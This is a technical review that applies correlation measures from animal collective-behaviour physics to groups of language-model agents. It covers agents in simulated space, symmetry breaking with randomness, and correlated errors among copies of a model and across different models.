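Subtracting the group average also constrains the correlation mathematically. Let x_i be the state of individual i, m the average over the group, and δ_i = x_i − m. The deviations sum to zero, and so does the square of their sum:

0 = (Σ_i δ_i)² = Σ_i δ_i² + Σ_{i≠j} δ_i δ_j

The last sum is therefore −Σ_i δ_i², or −NV if V is the average squared deviation. It has N(N − 1) terms, so the average product is −V/(N − 1). Dividing by V, as C(r) does, leaves

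average of C over all pairs = −1/(N − 1)

The same holds for velocities, with dot products in place of ordinary ones. Nothing in the derivation refers to the coupling J, so the average is the same for individuals that influence one another strongly and for individuals that have never met. (If all states are identical, V is 0 and C is undefined.)

For tracked animals this problem is manageable. If close pairs have positive correlations, other pairs must have negative ones to balance them, so C(r) must cross zero. *Correlation functions as a tool to study collective behaviour phenomena* (2021) calls the crossing an artefact, though a useful one near an ordering threshold. Cavagna and colleagues made use of the crossing by comparing flocks of different sizes. When they gave the recorded birds artificial deviations whose correlation faded over a fixed distance, the crossing stayed near that distance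 in flocks of every size. With the real deviations, it occurred at greater distances in larger flocks.

C is uninformative when all agents read one another. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, every agent saw the opinions of all the others, so all pairs were equally close and C could only equal −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.02 for 50 agents. In the invented log, the answers after R's objection are +1, +1 and −1, with an average of 1/3 and deviations of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The three pairwise products of these deviations average −4/9, the average squared deviation is 8/9, and their ratio, C, is −0.5. C is −0.5 again after P switches to "hold", and it would be the same for three agents that split two to one without exchanging any messages.

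The remedy is to take the average from somewhere else. A researcher can run the same group many times and subtract each agent's own average over all runs. The deviations within one run then no longer have to cancel. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents calculated in this way, and V is now the variance of one agent's answer over the runs, the variance of the group opinion is

Var(m) = (V/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

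For 1,000 agents with a majority force of 0.75, the variance of m multiplied by N is about 4 and V is 1, so ρ is about 0.003. For independent agents ρ is 0. Subtracting the group average would give −0.001 in both cases. The sum of the correlations between one agent and the 999 others is a better measure than ρ, because it comes to 3 even though each correlation is only 0.003. All runs have to use the same question, since otherwise the answers of independent agents would vary together from one question to the next.

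Physicists have the same difficulty with magnets in which every unit acts on every other. *Long-range interacting quantum systems* (2021) states that such a system has no concept of length, and so no correlation length. The paper instead uses a correlation number, which is roughly the number of units that fluctuate together. *Quantum magnetism on small-world networks* (2021) gives the rule for how this number grows near the ordering threshold. For majority-following agents, the rule makes the correlation number proportional to 1/(1 − β)², with the threshold at β = 1. If the constant of proportionality is about 1, the correlation number is about 16 agents for β = 0.75 and 400 for β = 0.95. A group much smaller than its correlation number behaves almost as if it were exactly at the threshold, so β = 0.95 would be hard to distinguish from β = 1 in an experiment with 50 agents.

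*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a measure made for language models. It starts from A, the probability that two randomly drawn agents give the same answer after communicating, and converts it into a correlation and an effective team size:

ρ = (N·A − 1) / (N − 1)

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives N_eff = 1/A. This avoids the problem of subtracting the average, but it treats all agreement as correlation. Fifty independent agents that each flip a fair coin agree about half the time, so their effective size is only about 2. The measure is more informative for questions with many possible answers, where independent agents would rarely agree by chance.

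### Steps through the network

If agents can't all read one another, the obvious substitute for distance is the number of steps a message takes from one agent to another. In a chain or ring of agents, steps work much like metres, and a correlation that fades along the chain has a length, as in the telephone game. Real message networks are usually less regular, and distance in them may also depend on direction. In the invented log, R's messages reach Q in one step, but Q's can reach R only through P, in two steps.

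Networks with many links pose a harder problem, because they are only a few steps across. Suppose 1,000 agents each exchange messages with ten others. An agent has 10 others at one step, up to 90 at two and up to 810 at three, which is most of the group. In *Correlations in interacting systems with a network topology*, Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes calculated that in the Ising model on such a network, the correlation between two units falls exponentially with the number of steps between them, even at the ordering threshold. With ten links per agent, it falls ninefold at each step, from 0.11 at one step to 0.012 at two and 0.0014 at three.

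At the threshold, the correlation between two agents falls ninefold with each step between them, but the number of agents at that distance grows ninefold, so each distance contributes the same total correlation, about 1.1. The whole group is responding, though the effect in any one pair is too small to see. On a three-dimensional lattice of magnets, the correlation at the threshold fades much more slowly. The correlation length in steps is therefore a poor guide for well-connected agents, because it would suggest that influence barely gets past an agent's immediate contacts. The summed correlation is still meaningful if the deviations are computed from repeated runs.

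Counting steps can also err in the other direction. In a simulated sheet of glass, *Ring correlations in random networks* (2016) found spurious long-range correlations between rings of atoms when it measured distance in steps, but none beyond about third neighbours when it measured distance in space. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) measured distance in a simulated flock in steps, assuming that over long distances the number of steps is proportional to the distance in metres. That is reasonable for a flock, where positions determine which members are neighbours, but AI agents have no positions that could be used to check or correct the count.

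Density translates into the number of agents that each agent can read. More neighbours made midge swarms more correlated, but most of De Marzo and colleagues' models followed the majority less closely as the list of other agents grew, so the effect need not have the same sign. Nearest-neighbour rules keep their form, since each agent responds to those it can read, but all of these are one step away, so none is nearest. The designer has also chosen how many agents each one responds to, a number that a biologist would have to discover.

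Of these measures, the speed at which a turn travels through a group keeps its meaning most clearly when applied to AI agents. When one starling changes direction, the change crosses the flock very quickly, according to the review *Colloquium* (2017). In a network of agents, a researcher can give one agent a new fact and record how many rounds pass before agents two, three or four steps away change their answers. If agents act once per round and see only earlier rounds, the fact can't travel faster than one step per round, so the researcher learns about the agents from how far the speed falls below that maximum. If every agent reads every other agent, the fact reaches them all at the same time and there is no speed to measure.

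### Similar contexts and similar roles

Neighbouring animals see much the same things, so two agents could be treated as close together when their contexts are similar. A researcher could count the messages the contexts share or compare their embeddings. The resulting correlation length is easy to calculate, but it measures how far two contexts can differ before the model's answers diverge, and it provides little evidence of interaction. Copies of a model with nearly identical contexts assign nearly identical probabilities to their answers, so they will deviate from the group average in similar ways even if neither has read anything the other wrote.

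Messages also change contexts, so agents become "closer" by talking to each other. At a minimum, distance should be calculated from the agents' contexts before the first message. Density is then the number of agents with nearly duplicate contexts, which helps in judging how varied a group is. A nearest-neighbour rule makes sense only if the software enforces it, such as by showing each agent the seven stored messages most similar to its task. A travelling turn has no speed, because similarity between contexts isn't a path that anything moves along.

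When distance between agents is defined by role, such as programmer, tester or reviewer, it usually has only two values, "same" and "different". The correlation over all pairs must average −1/(N − 1), so if the correlation within roles is positive, the correlation between roles must be negative. Attanasi and colleagues warn of a related error in studying swarms. If a researcher mistakes two unrelated swarms flying in opposite directions for one, the average velocity is zero, so subtracting it removes nothing and the correlation appears very large.

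Assigned roles can produce a large correlation sum among agents that never interact. Suppose ten agents are told to argue for releasing some software, ten are told to argue against it, and none exchange messages. If all follow their instructions, the group's average opinion is 0 and each agent deviates from it by +1 or −1. Pairs in the same role have a correlation of 1, and the sum within roles, calculated like χ, is 9. That is 60 times the baseline for midges and higher than the average for any swarm in the supplementary data. Subtracting each role's average opinion instead of the group's would remove this correlation.

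| Measure | Steps in the network | Similarity of contexts | Similarity of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation length | Works on chains and rings, misleading on well-connected networks | Shows how the model reacts to different texts | No length, only "same" or "different" |
| Density effect | Number of agents each one can read | Number of near-duplicate contexts | Number of agents per role |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | Set by the designer, without a ranking of neighbours | Only if software selects messages by similarity | Only if software sends messages by role |
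| Speed of a travelling turn | Steps per round | None | None, though work may pass between roles in a fixed order |

Such errors can also occur in animal studies, even though distance there is physical. Biologists often infer interaction rules from how an animal turns or speeds up when a neighbour is at a certain position. Perna, Gregoire and Mann (2014), in *A note on the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, simulated particles that never responded to one another. Each kept a fixed place relative to a common path, with random displacements. When analysed like real animals, the particles seemed to be attracted to their neighbours and to avoid collisions. With longer-lasting displacements, they also seemed to align. When the particles travelled one behind the other, the patterns resembled those measured in fish. When they travelled side by side, the patterns resembled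 those measured in pigeons.

Directional patterns in the data can also mislead. Martina-Perez (2025), in *Inverse statistics of active matter trajectories to distinguish interaction kernel anisotropy*, showed mathematically that velocities can be correlated differently in front of an individual than beside it, even if the force between individuals depends only on the distance between them.

Perna and colleagues also found apparent leadership. The particle behind seemed to follow the one in front because the one in front reached each bend earlier and so turned first. A team of agents working through a common plan can appear to have a leader in the same way. If the programmer's task on each file comes before the tester's, the tester will write about each file shortly after the programmer does, whether or not the tester reads the programmer's messages.

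## Language-model agents placed in simulated space

Agents that only exchange messages have no positions, so the distance between them can't be measured. Several research groups have avoided this problem by placing language-model agents in a simulated space, where they move like birds or ants and leave movement tracks. Polarization, spacing and density then mean the same as they do for animals. The main remaining difference is that a language model chooses each individual's moves.

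### From position to prompt

The simulation has to describe each agent's surroundings in text and convert the model's answer into a movement. Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, simulated birds this way in the program NetLogo. At every step, the software finds the neighbours within a bird's range of vision and writes their positions and headings into a prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The prompt also contains three rules from Boids, a 1987 flocking simulation, with a maximum turn for each: turn away from birds that are too close, turn towards the neighbours' average heading, and turn towards their average position.

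In one example, a bird is heading at 138 degrees on the compass. Its only neighbour is 0.53 units to the east and 3.69 to the south, heading at 248 degrees. The neighbour is 3.73 units away, beyond the minimum distance of 1.5, so the bird doesn't turn away. Matching the neighbour's heading would take a clockwise turn of 110 degrees, but the bird can turn at most 5 degrees to do this. It then turns another 3 degrees towards the neighbour, the maximum for that adjustment, which gives a new heading of 146 degrees. The model's sample reply also gives 146, even though it mistakes the neighbour's heading of 248 degrees for the direction towards the neighbour, which is about 172. The mistake doesn't change the result because both directions are clockwise from the bird's heading and more than 3 degrees from it, so the turn is limited to 3 degrees either way.

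Jimenez-Romero and colleagues went through five versions of the prompt, stopping once the flock performed about as well as the original program. With the first version, most replies surrounded the heading with explanations that the software couldn't read. Later replies often had roughly the right number of degrees but pointed the opposite way, until the prompt specified the compass convention. Asking for a rationale before the heading and telling the model to turn by the shorter route both helped a lot. The simulation can't show that language models flock without being told to, because the prompt contains the rules and was tuned to produce flocking.

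Even the layout of the description affects how well agents perform. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents searching a grid for energy either a list of relative positions, such as a source two cells west and one cell north, or a map of the same surroundings drawn with text characters. Agents collected two to three times as much energy with the list. Unlike an animal's senses, an agent's perception is therefore partly chosen by the experimenter.

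### Birds and boids

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues replaced 5 of 30 rule-based birds with birds guided by GPT-4o and ran the mixed flock five times for 800 steps. The headings of both kinds of bird converged similarly, but stayed somewhat further apart than in a purely rule-based flock. The model-guided birds kept to the edges and had far fewer collisions. They also had fewer aligned neighbours, meaning birds one to five units away with a heading within 15 degrees of their own. The median was 5.4 for the model-guided birds, 9.4 for the rule-based birds around them and 11.2 in the purely rule-based flock.

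Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that the model is cautious, or that it represents distance differently. The error in the sample reply is another possible explanation. A bird that mistakes its neighbours' heading for the direction towards them will align with the flock but won't be drawn into it, so it will tend to stay at the edge. Because 25 of the 30 birds followed a fixed program, little can be inferred from the flock's overall order about what 30 model-guided birds would do.

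Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, ran a flock made up entirely of model-guided boids, but it had only three members. At each step, every boid sent a GPT model (version not stated) three prompts, one for each rule. The prompt lists the other boids and gives a radius, and the model has to work out which boids fall within it. In 30 trials of five steps each, the classic program scored higher on keeping the group together and preventing crowding, and the model-driven version varied more from trial to trial. Three boids with random headings already have an average polarization of about 0.5, so a group this small is a poor test of order.

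The groups are small because the language model is slow. The 30 trials took 3.53 seconds in total with the classic program and 1,054 seconds with the language model, which answered 1,350 prompts. At that pace, 1,000 boids over 40 steps, comparable to a filmed flock of starlings, would need 120,000 prompts and about 26 hours if the prompts ran one after another.

### Swarms on a grid

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm Intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SwarmBench, a set of five tasks for about a dozen agents on a grid. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, knows its own coordinates and has a record of its last five rounds. It can broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters, which agents in view read in the next round. All agents act at the same time. Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models, released between mid-2024 and spring 2025, five times on each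 task.

| Task | What earns points | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Enclosing a prey that moves two cells a round | 9.6 (o4-mini) | 0.6 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Synchronization | Switching all agents' lights together, alternately on and off | 12.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.2 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Foraging | Carrying food to a nest | 5.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0 (two models) |
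| Flocking | Moving closer to a prescribed formation | 9.4 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2.7 (o3-mini) |
| Transport | Pushing a heavy block out of an exit and escaping | 0.71 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0 (eleven models) |

The scores are unstable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 12.6 has a standard deviation of 9.6. Only two models scored at all on Transport, and their scores are consistent with one successful run out of five for each. These models are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

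Unlike flocking in biology, "flocking" here means forming a shape, such as a hollow square, and the score measures how much closer the agents have come to it. A group that has completed the square and stands still gets full marks but has a polarization of 0, because Ruan and colleagues give an agent that stays put a movement vector of zero. If half the agents on a grid move east while the other half stand still, polarization is 0.5, although no two agents are heading in different directions. This problem hardly arises with starlings or midges, which are always moving.

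Ruan and colleagues also checked which features of a run correlated with high scores. They conclude that success depended mainly on physical coordination, such as agents pushing together, and less on message content. Their results for individual tasks are more mixed. In Pursuit, the best single predictor was the proportion of digits in the messages, which probably reflects agents sharing coordinates, and in Synchronization it was average message length. Such correlations can also arise because better models both write more useful messages and play better.

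Agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to drift towards the bottom right of the grid even when their target was elsewhere. Copies that share such a drift have high polarization even if they don't respond to one another, as do birds migrating in the same direction.

The same difficulty affects the clearest attempt to measure polarization in model-driven agents. Masumori and Ikegami based their experiments on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs gather resources. Their agents lived on a 30 × 30 grid, saw the 5 × 5 cells around them and died if their energy ran out. In one experiment, up to 60 agents gathered around two energy-rich patches, and Masumori and Ikegami computed the polarization in each patch separately. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) agents had early periods of polarization above 0.8, which faded once energy was plentiful. GPT-4o (2024) agents had moderate but lasting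 polarization in one patch.

Masumori and Ikegami read the episodes as a sign of separate social groups, perhaps even "cultures". That goes well beyond the evidence, because they give no baseline for agents that move independently. If a patch held five agents that each moved in one of the four directions at random, polarization would exceed 0.8 in about 4% of steps. With 30 such agents it would almost never do so, so the interpretation depends heavily on how many agents were in the patch. In tests with single agents, they found more long-distance movement than a random walk would produce. Agents that keep moving in the same direction would stay aligned for several steps after aligning by chance, which would look like an episode of coordination.

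Neighbouring agents also see many of the same energy sources and may move the same way for that reason. GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stopped moving once they had enough energy, which can explain the decline in polarization, because stationary agents lower it whether or not the moving agents agree on a direction. A suitable baseline would use the same map and model but leave the other agents out of every prompt.

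All four studies report headings, distances or task scores. None computes the connected correlation as a function of distance, although the simulated positions make it possible. This measure revealed collective behaviour in disordered midge swarms.

### Identical agents and ties

Animals and physical particles are never perfectly predictable. In the Vicsek model of flocking, the error in each particle's direction represents variation in the environment and limits on what an individual can sense and process, according to *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026). A language model, however, may give the same answer every time. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues ran into this in a second experiment, with simulated ants and a sampling temperature of 0. They instructed ants that had no food and smelled no trail to turn randomly, but the turns remained biased, especially near the nest.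 They then added "random" to the permitted turns, and NetLogo picked left or right whenever the model chose it.

A lack of randomness is a particular problem for copies of the same model. Suppose two copies have to do different jobs, testing and reviewing, but both are currently testing. Each is shown that the other has the same job, and they act at the same time. A deterministic model's answer depends only on what it is shown, so both copies stay or both switch. They then have the same job and see the same thing again, so they remain tied in every later round, however capable the model is. Wang, whose 81 agents each had to take a different role from their neighbours, cites proofs of this obstacle from distributed computing theory.

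To break the tie, the two copies need different names, different information, separate turns or some randomness. If each independently switches jobs with probability p, exactly one of them switches with probability

2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 the tie lasts two rounds on average, and with p = 0.01 about 50. Sampling therefore helps only if the model assigns both answers a substantial probability.

In November 2026, Wang tested whether four current models do so. Each query was independent, with no memory or messages, and the prompts differed only in the states of the agent and its neighbours. In the simplest test, an agent played a single magnetic spin with four neighbours, and a scoring rule rewarded agreement with the majority. Every model chose the higher-scoring state in all 256 queries.

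A spin in a real magnet sometimes takes the worse state. If S is the sum of the four neighbouring spins and T is the physical temperature, it points up with probability

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−2S/T))

With S = 2 and T = 4 this is 73%. Wang told the agents the temperature, but all four models returned the more probable state at every temperature. Two of them did so even though they had computed the correct probability in their reasoning. In one reply, a model wrote, "I have no random number generator here, so I took the more likely outcome". When a tool supplied a random number, the answers followed the formula, but Wang points out that a line of code would do the same.

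The formula is De Marzo and colleagues' adoption curve with S/T in place of βm. The older models in their study followed that curve without any such tool. The difference may arise because their question had no best answer, while each of Wang's tests had one under the stated rule.

### An optional die

In the role-assignment task, Wang told the agents the goal and offered them the adjustable die, without saying when to roll it. He first tested single agents at a local optimum, where every change makes things worse. One neighbour had the agent's role, two had the second role and three had the third, so staying left one conflict and switching would leave two or three.

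Models left this position only on a roll of the die. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 21 of 96 queries, with average weights of 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the switch that adds one conflict and 0.003 for the worse switch. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left in 4 of 2,096 queries, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B never left.

When Wang asked for reasons in a separate set of queries, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the symmetry argument in all ten replies in which it left: the neighbour with the same role sees the same situation, so if both stay, the conflict remains. The argument is sound for agents that act simultaneously, but neighbours on Wang's grid never do, and the prompt didn't mention the timing. On the grid, the roll lets a stuck agent accept an extra conflict for a while, which gives the agents around it a chance to rearrange.

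Wang used the single-agent results to simulate a simple rule, which gave Claude Opus 5.5 a 94% chance of reaching zero conflicts within 40 rounds and the other models at most 8%. Consistent with this, only the full groups running on Claude Opus 5.5 reached zero. These groups left local optima by rolling in 364 of 1,373 updates, and the number of conflicts sometimes rose on the way. Claude Opus 5.5 also never rolled when it had no conflict, so its solution stayed in place. A magnet at a fixed temperature can't do both, because heat strong enough to free it from a local optimum also keeps disturbing the solved state.

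Wang's other experiment is closer to animal movement. Six agents travel in each direction around a circular track with three lanes. All twelve are called birds in the prompt. Each agent sees two cells ahead and behind in every lane. It can move ahead, move ahead into a neighbouring lane or stay, and all agents act at once. Two agents that meet head-on get past each other only if their moves differ. If both swerve into the same cell, neither moves.

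Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each had four runs of 100 rounds, one with the die and one without for each of two starting arrangements. In five of the eight runs, including all four with Claude Opus 5.5, every lane ended up one-way, and no agent was blocked in the last 20 rounds. The rules don't assign directions to lanes, and the inner lane ended up anticlockwise in two of these runs and clockwise in three. The polarization of headings along the track, calculated over all agents, stays at 0 because six agents always face each way. Calculated for each lane separately, it rises to 1 as the lanes become one-way.

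The die had a different effect on each model. Without it, blocked GPT-6.2 Astra agents repeated their answer about 19 times out of 20 when they met the same situation again. About three of the twelve agents were stuck in an average round, and the lanes never sorted. With the die, fewer than 1.5 agents were stuck on average, and the lanes sorted in one of two runs. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time without a die, and its lanes took longer to settle when it had one. GPT-6.2 Astra rolled the die in about half or more of its head-on encounters but never used it to leave a local optimum on the grid, so a model's use of randomness depends on the task. These are single runs of small groups, and Wang calls the results observations rather than statistics.

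Placing agents in space makes it clear how to measure their distances and headings, but it doesn't give them the noise that animals and particles naturally have. Physicists locate the transition from disorder to order by plotting polarization against the amount of noise. Sampling temperature can't be used in place of that amount, since Wang found that raising it changed the wording of the answers but not how often a model chose a worse option. If the software adds the noise, the researcher can control it, but the model may then only be following a rule the researcher already knew. If the model decides when to roll a die, the noise becomes part of the agent's behaviour, and the researcher has to measure it for each model and task.

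## Agreement among copies that do not interact

Copies of a model answer with little noise, which can keep two copies tied and also makes larger groups agree, even if they have never exchanged a message. For example, if 50 copies each say "yes" with probability 0.9, like the earlier model that answers "release" nine times out of ten, their group opinion m is about 0.8 even though none of them has read another's answer. Chance changes this only a little, and about three quarters of such groups score between 0.7 and 0.9.

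The chance level of |m| for 50 fair coins is 0.11, so a researcher who used it as the baseline would conclude that the agents had coordinated. De Marzo and colleagues' agents would also settle at an |m| of 0.8 if they had no preference and a majority force of about 1.37, so a single vote count can't show which kind of group produced it.

### Why copies agree

The probability of 0.9 comes from the model's weights and the context. Copies share the weights by definition, and often much of the context. Giving copies different prompts doesn't necessarily reduce agreement. If one prompt raises the probability of "yes" to 0.98 for half of the copies and another lowers it to 0.82 for the rest, m is still 0.8.

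A low sampling temperature strengthens whatever preference the model has. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would raise these copies' m from 0.8 to 0.98. (This holds for an answer drawn in one piece. A model that reasons first draws many pieces before it answers, so the effect of temperature is harder to predict.)

Although the copies usually agree, their answers to this one question are uncorrelated. If one says "no", the others are no more likely to say "no". This changes if the copies share random numbers. The software draws answers using random numbers determined by a starting number called the seed, so copies with the same context and the same seed should give identical answers. Fifty of them would all say "yes" in 90% of runs and all say "no" in the other 10%. The average of m over many runs would still be 0.8, but the agents would switch together from run to run, as strongly coupled agents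 do. Subtracting each agent's own average over repeated runs avoids the problem with the group average but doesn't remove this correlation.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows that shared seeds have this kind of effect in practice. Ali had small models answer whole sets of test questions 30 to 100 times and checked whether some questions tended to be right or wrong in the same passes. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no such pattern in any of 12 experiments. The pattern was strong in all three experiments where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a handful of worked examples. In the one with a shared seed, a random number that favoured the letter B at some point favoured it in every question whose answer came at that point. In the two with shared examples, one of the models, Llama-3-8B, copied the letters of the example answers.

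Ali's experiments linked different questions answered by one model, but a seed or example prompt shared by a group of agents should link the agents in the same way. The test is better at detecting weak effects spread over many questions than effects confined to a few, so the 12 negative results don't rule out small clusters.

Models can also prefer a label regardless of what it stands for, as De Marzo and colleagues found with "yes". Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies to Ali's multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was good when the correct answer was A and worse than random guessing otherwise. Copies of it would look unanimous on almost any question with four lettered options.

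### A common error and a residual

Copies that answer each question independently can still be strongly correlated over a set of questions. Suppose the 50 copies say "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and "no" with probability 0.9 on the other half. If "yes" is scored as +1 and "no" as −1, each copy's expected score is 0.8 on the first half and −0.8 on the second, which averages to 0 over the whole set. The correlation between two copies is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because both lean the same way on each question.

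Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this kind of correlation on a large scale. They used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants of a conference drank. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion weights answered 529 of these questions, about 350 times each for most models, which gave 2.51 million answers. All of these answers came before any communication. Because the true values span many powers of ten, they measured the error of answer k to question j on a logarithmic scale:

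e_jk = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

An error of 1 means that the estimate is ten times too high. They then split each error into three parts:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the additional error that all its answers to question j have in common, and u_jk is the residual, which differs from answer to answer. If A is the variance of c_j over the questions and B is the average variance of the residuals on one question, the common share of the variance is

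ρ = A / (A + B)

The median ρ over the 15 models was 0.906. A model that overestimates a quantity a hundredfold will usually do so every time it is asked.

The effective number of agents follows from this split. When N copies average their answers on the logarithmic scale, μ and c_j stay as they are, and only the residuals partly cancel. The variance of the team's error is therefore A + B/N. If the errors were independent in full, n answers would have a variance of (A + B)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

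N_eff = (A + B) / (A + B/N) = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 30 copies and ρ = 0.906, N_eff is 30/27.3, or 1.10. N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, however many copies are added. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses the same formula for N_eff but gets ρ from how often agents agree, whereas here ρ comes from their errors.

| Source of the answers | ρ | N_eff of 5 | N_eff of 30 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
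| Errors independent in full | 0 | 5 | 30 | none |
| One model, gpt-oss-20b, counting objects in containers | 0.19 | 2.82 | 4.54 | 5.15 |
| Different models, Fermi questions | 0.59 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Copies of one model, Fermi questions (median) | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Teams of 30 reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. The second row of the table shows that ρ also depends on the questions. On that row's set of only 15 questions, gpt-oss-20b's answers varied much more, and a team of 30 reduced its error by about 22%.

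*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that each extract a value with some error. It concludes that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove the part of the error that all copies of a base model share.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, usually switching near a million, but this tendency explains only about 17% of A. The rest of the common error could come from similar training text, from the questions themselves or from mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing these made little difference.

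### Runs with different prompts

A ρ of 0.906 can arise without the agents influencing one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested for influence by correlating the residuals of teammates on the same question in the same run. The correlations ranged from −0.010 to +0.032 depending on the model, which is what independent sampling produces. Real teams also had almost the same error as artificial teams assembled at random from a model's answers to the same question.

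They got a very different result when they pooled the runs. They had revised the prompt partway through the experiment, so some runs of a model used the old wording and others the new. When they measured residuals against the average over all runs, the correlation between teammates rose to as much as 0.65, though the agents were as independent as before. Teammates had the same prompt, so their answers deviated from the overall average in the same direction.

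Qwen3-8B has the highest value, 0.65, and its numbers show how a small difference between runs can have such a large effect. The question accounts for about 91.6% of its error variance, and the difference between runs for only 5.5%. Once the question's share is removed, 8.4% is left, and the difference between runs makes up about two thirds of that. The trap is therefore most serious for models whose answers vary little, which are also the models whose copies agree most.

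Comparing a group with its own average over repeated runs carries the same risk, because a changed prompt, a model update or a different set of examples halfway through would produce a correlation between agents that have never communicated.

### Debate and the common error

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own in two rounds. They measured dispersion as the spread of the middle half of a team's estimates. In teams of five, the typical dispersion fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 powers of ten. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions.

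The standard deviation of the common error c_j was 2.64 powers of ten both before and after the debate. Compared with one agent, averaging five answers and debating them reduced the error by 2.1% in total and generated fifteen times as much text. On a second data set, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's gained at least as much accuracy, while their dispersion roughly doubled. So the convergence came from reading the other answers, and the small gain in accuracy apparently came from having another try. In 22.5% of the teams, a software fault garbled some of the numbers shown to agents, but leaving those teams out did not change the results.

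Order and accuracy therefore have to be judged separately. Interaction did reduce the dispersion of the estimates, and an order parameter computed from them would rise as a result. But the number the agents agreed on was about as wrong as their separate answers.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several different models instead of copies of one model only partly removes the common error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one of them, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes.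 So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Random choice is a rather low baseline here, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess.

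Forecasting gives higher correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded 0 or 1 and is the same for every forecaster. If two forecasters each name a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.75, because both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The 0.77 may still reflect shared biases, and all three models did overestimate how likely events were, but the correlation alone is weak evidence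 of such biases. The comparison with people is only fair if the human correlations were calculated in the same way.

A related study, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), had three models judge how prediction markets should be resolved. Its results are easier to interpret because it recorded only whether each judgement was right. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and the correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, and when one model was wrong, a given second model would also be wrong in 18% of cases. With these correlations, the second model is also wrong in roughly 60 to 75% of cases.

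Mixing models helps somewhat. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams of copies of just one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Frontier models of 2026

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only open models, and although their prompts asked for brief reasoning, the models' built-in modes for longer reasoning were off. The figure of 0.906 may therefore not apply to the most capable systems. The evidence on those systems comes from other kinds of task. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) compares five models, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, in settings such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, where each copy of a model tries to work out what a teammate wants or believes.

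On teammates about whom the models had evidence, the error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of a model all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, it was about four fifths of the time.

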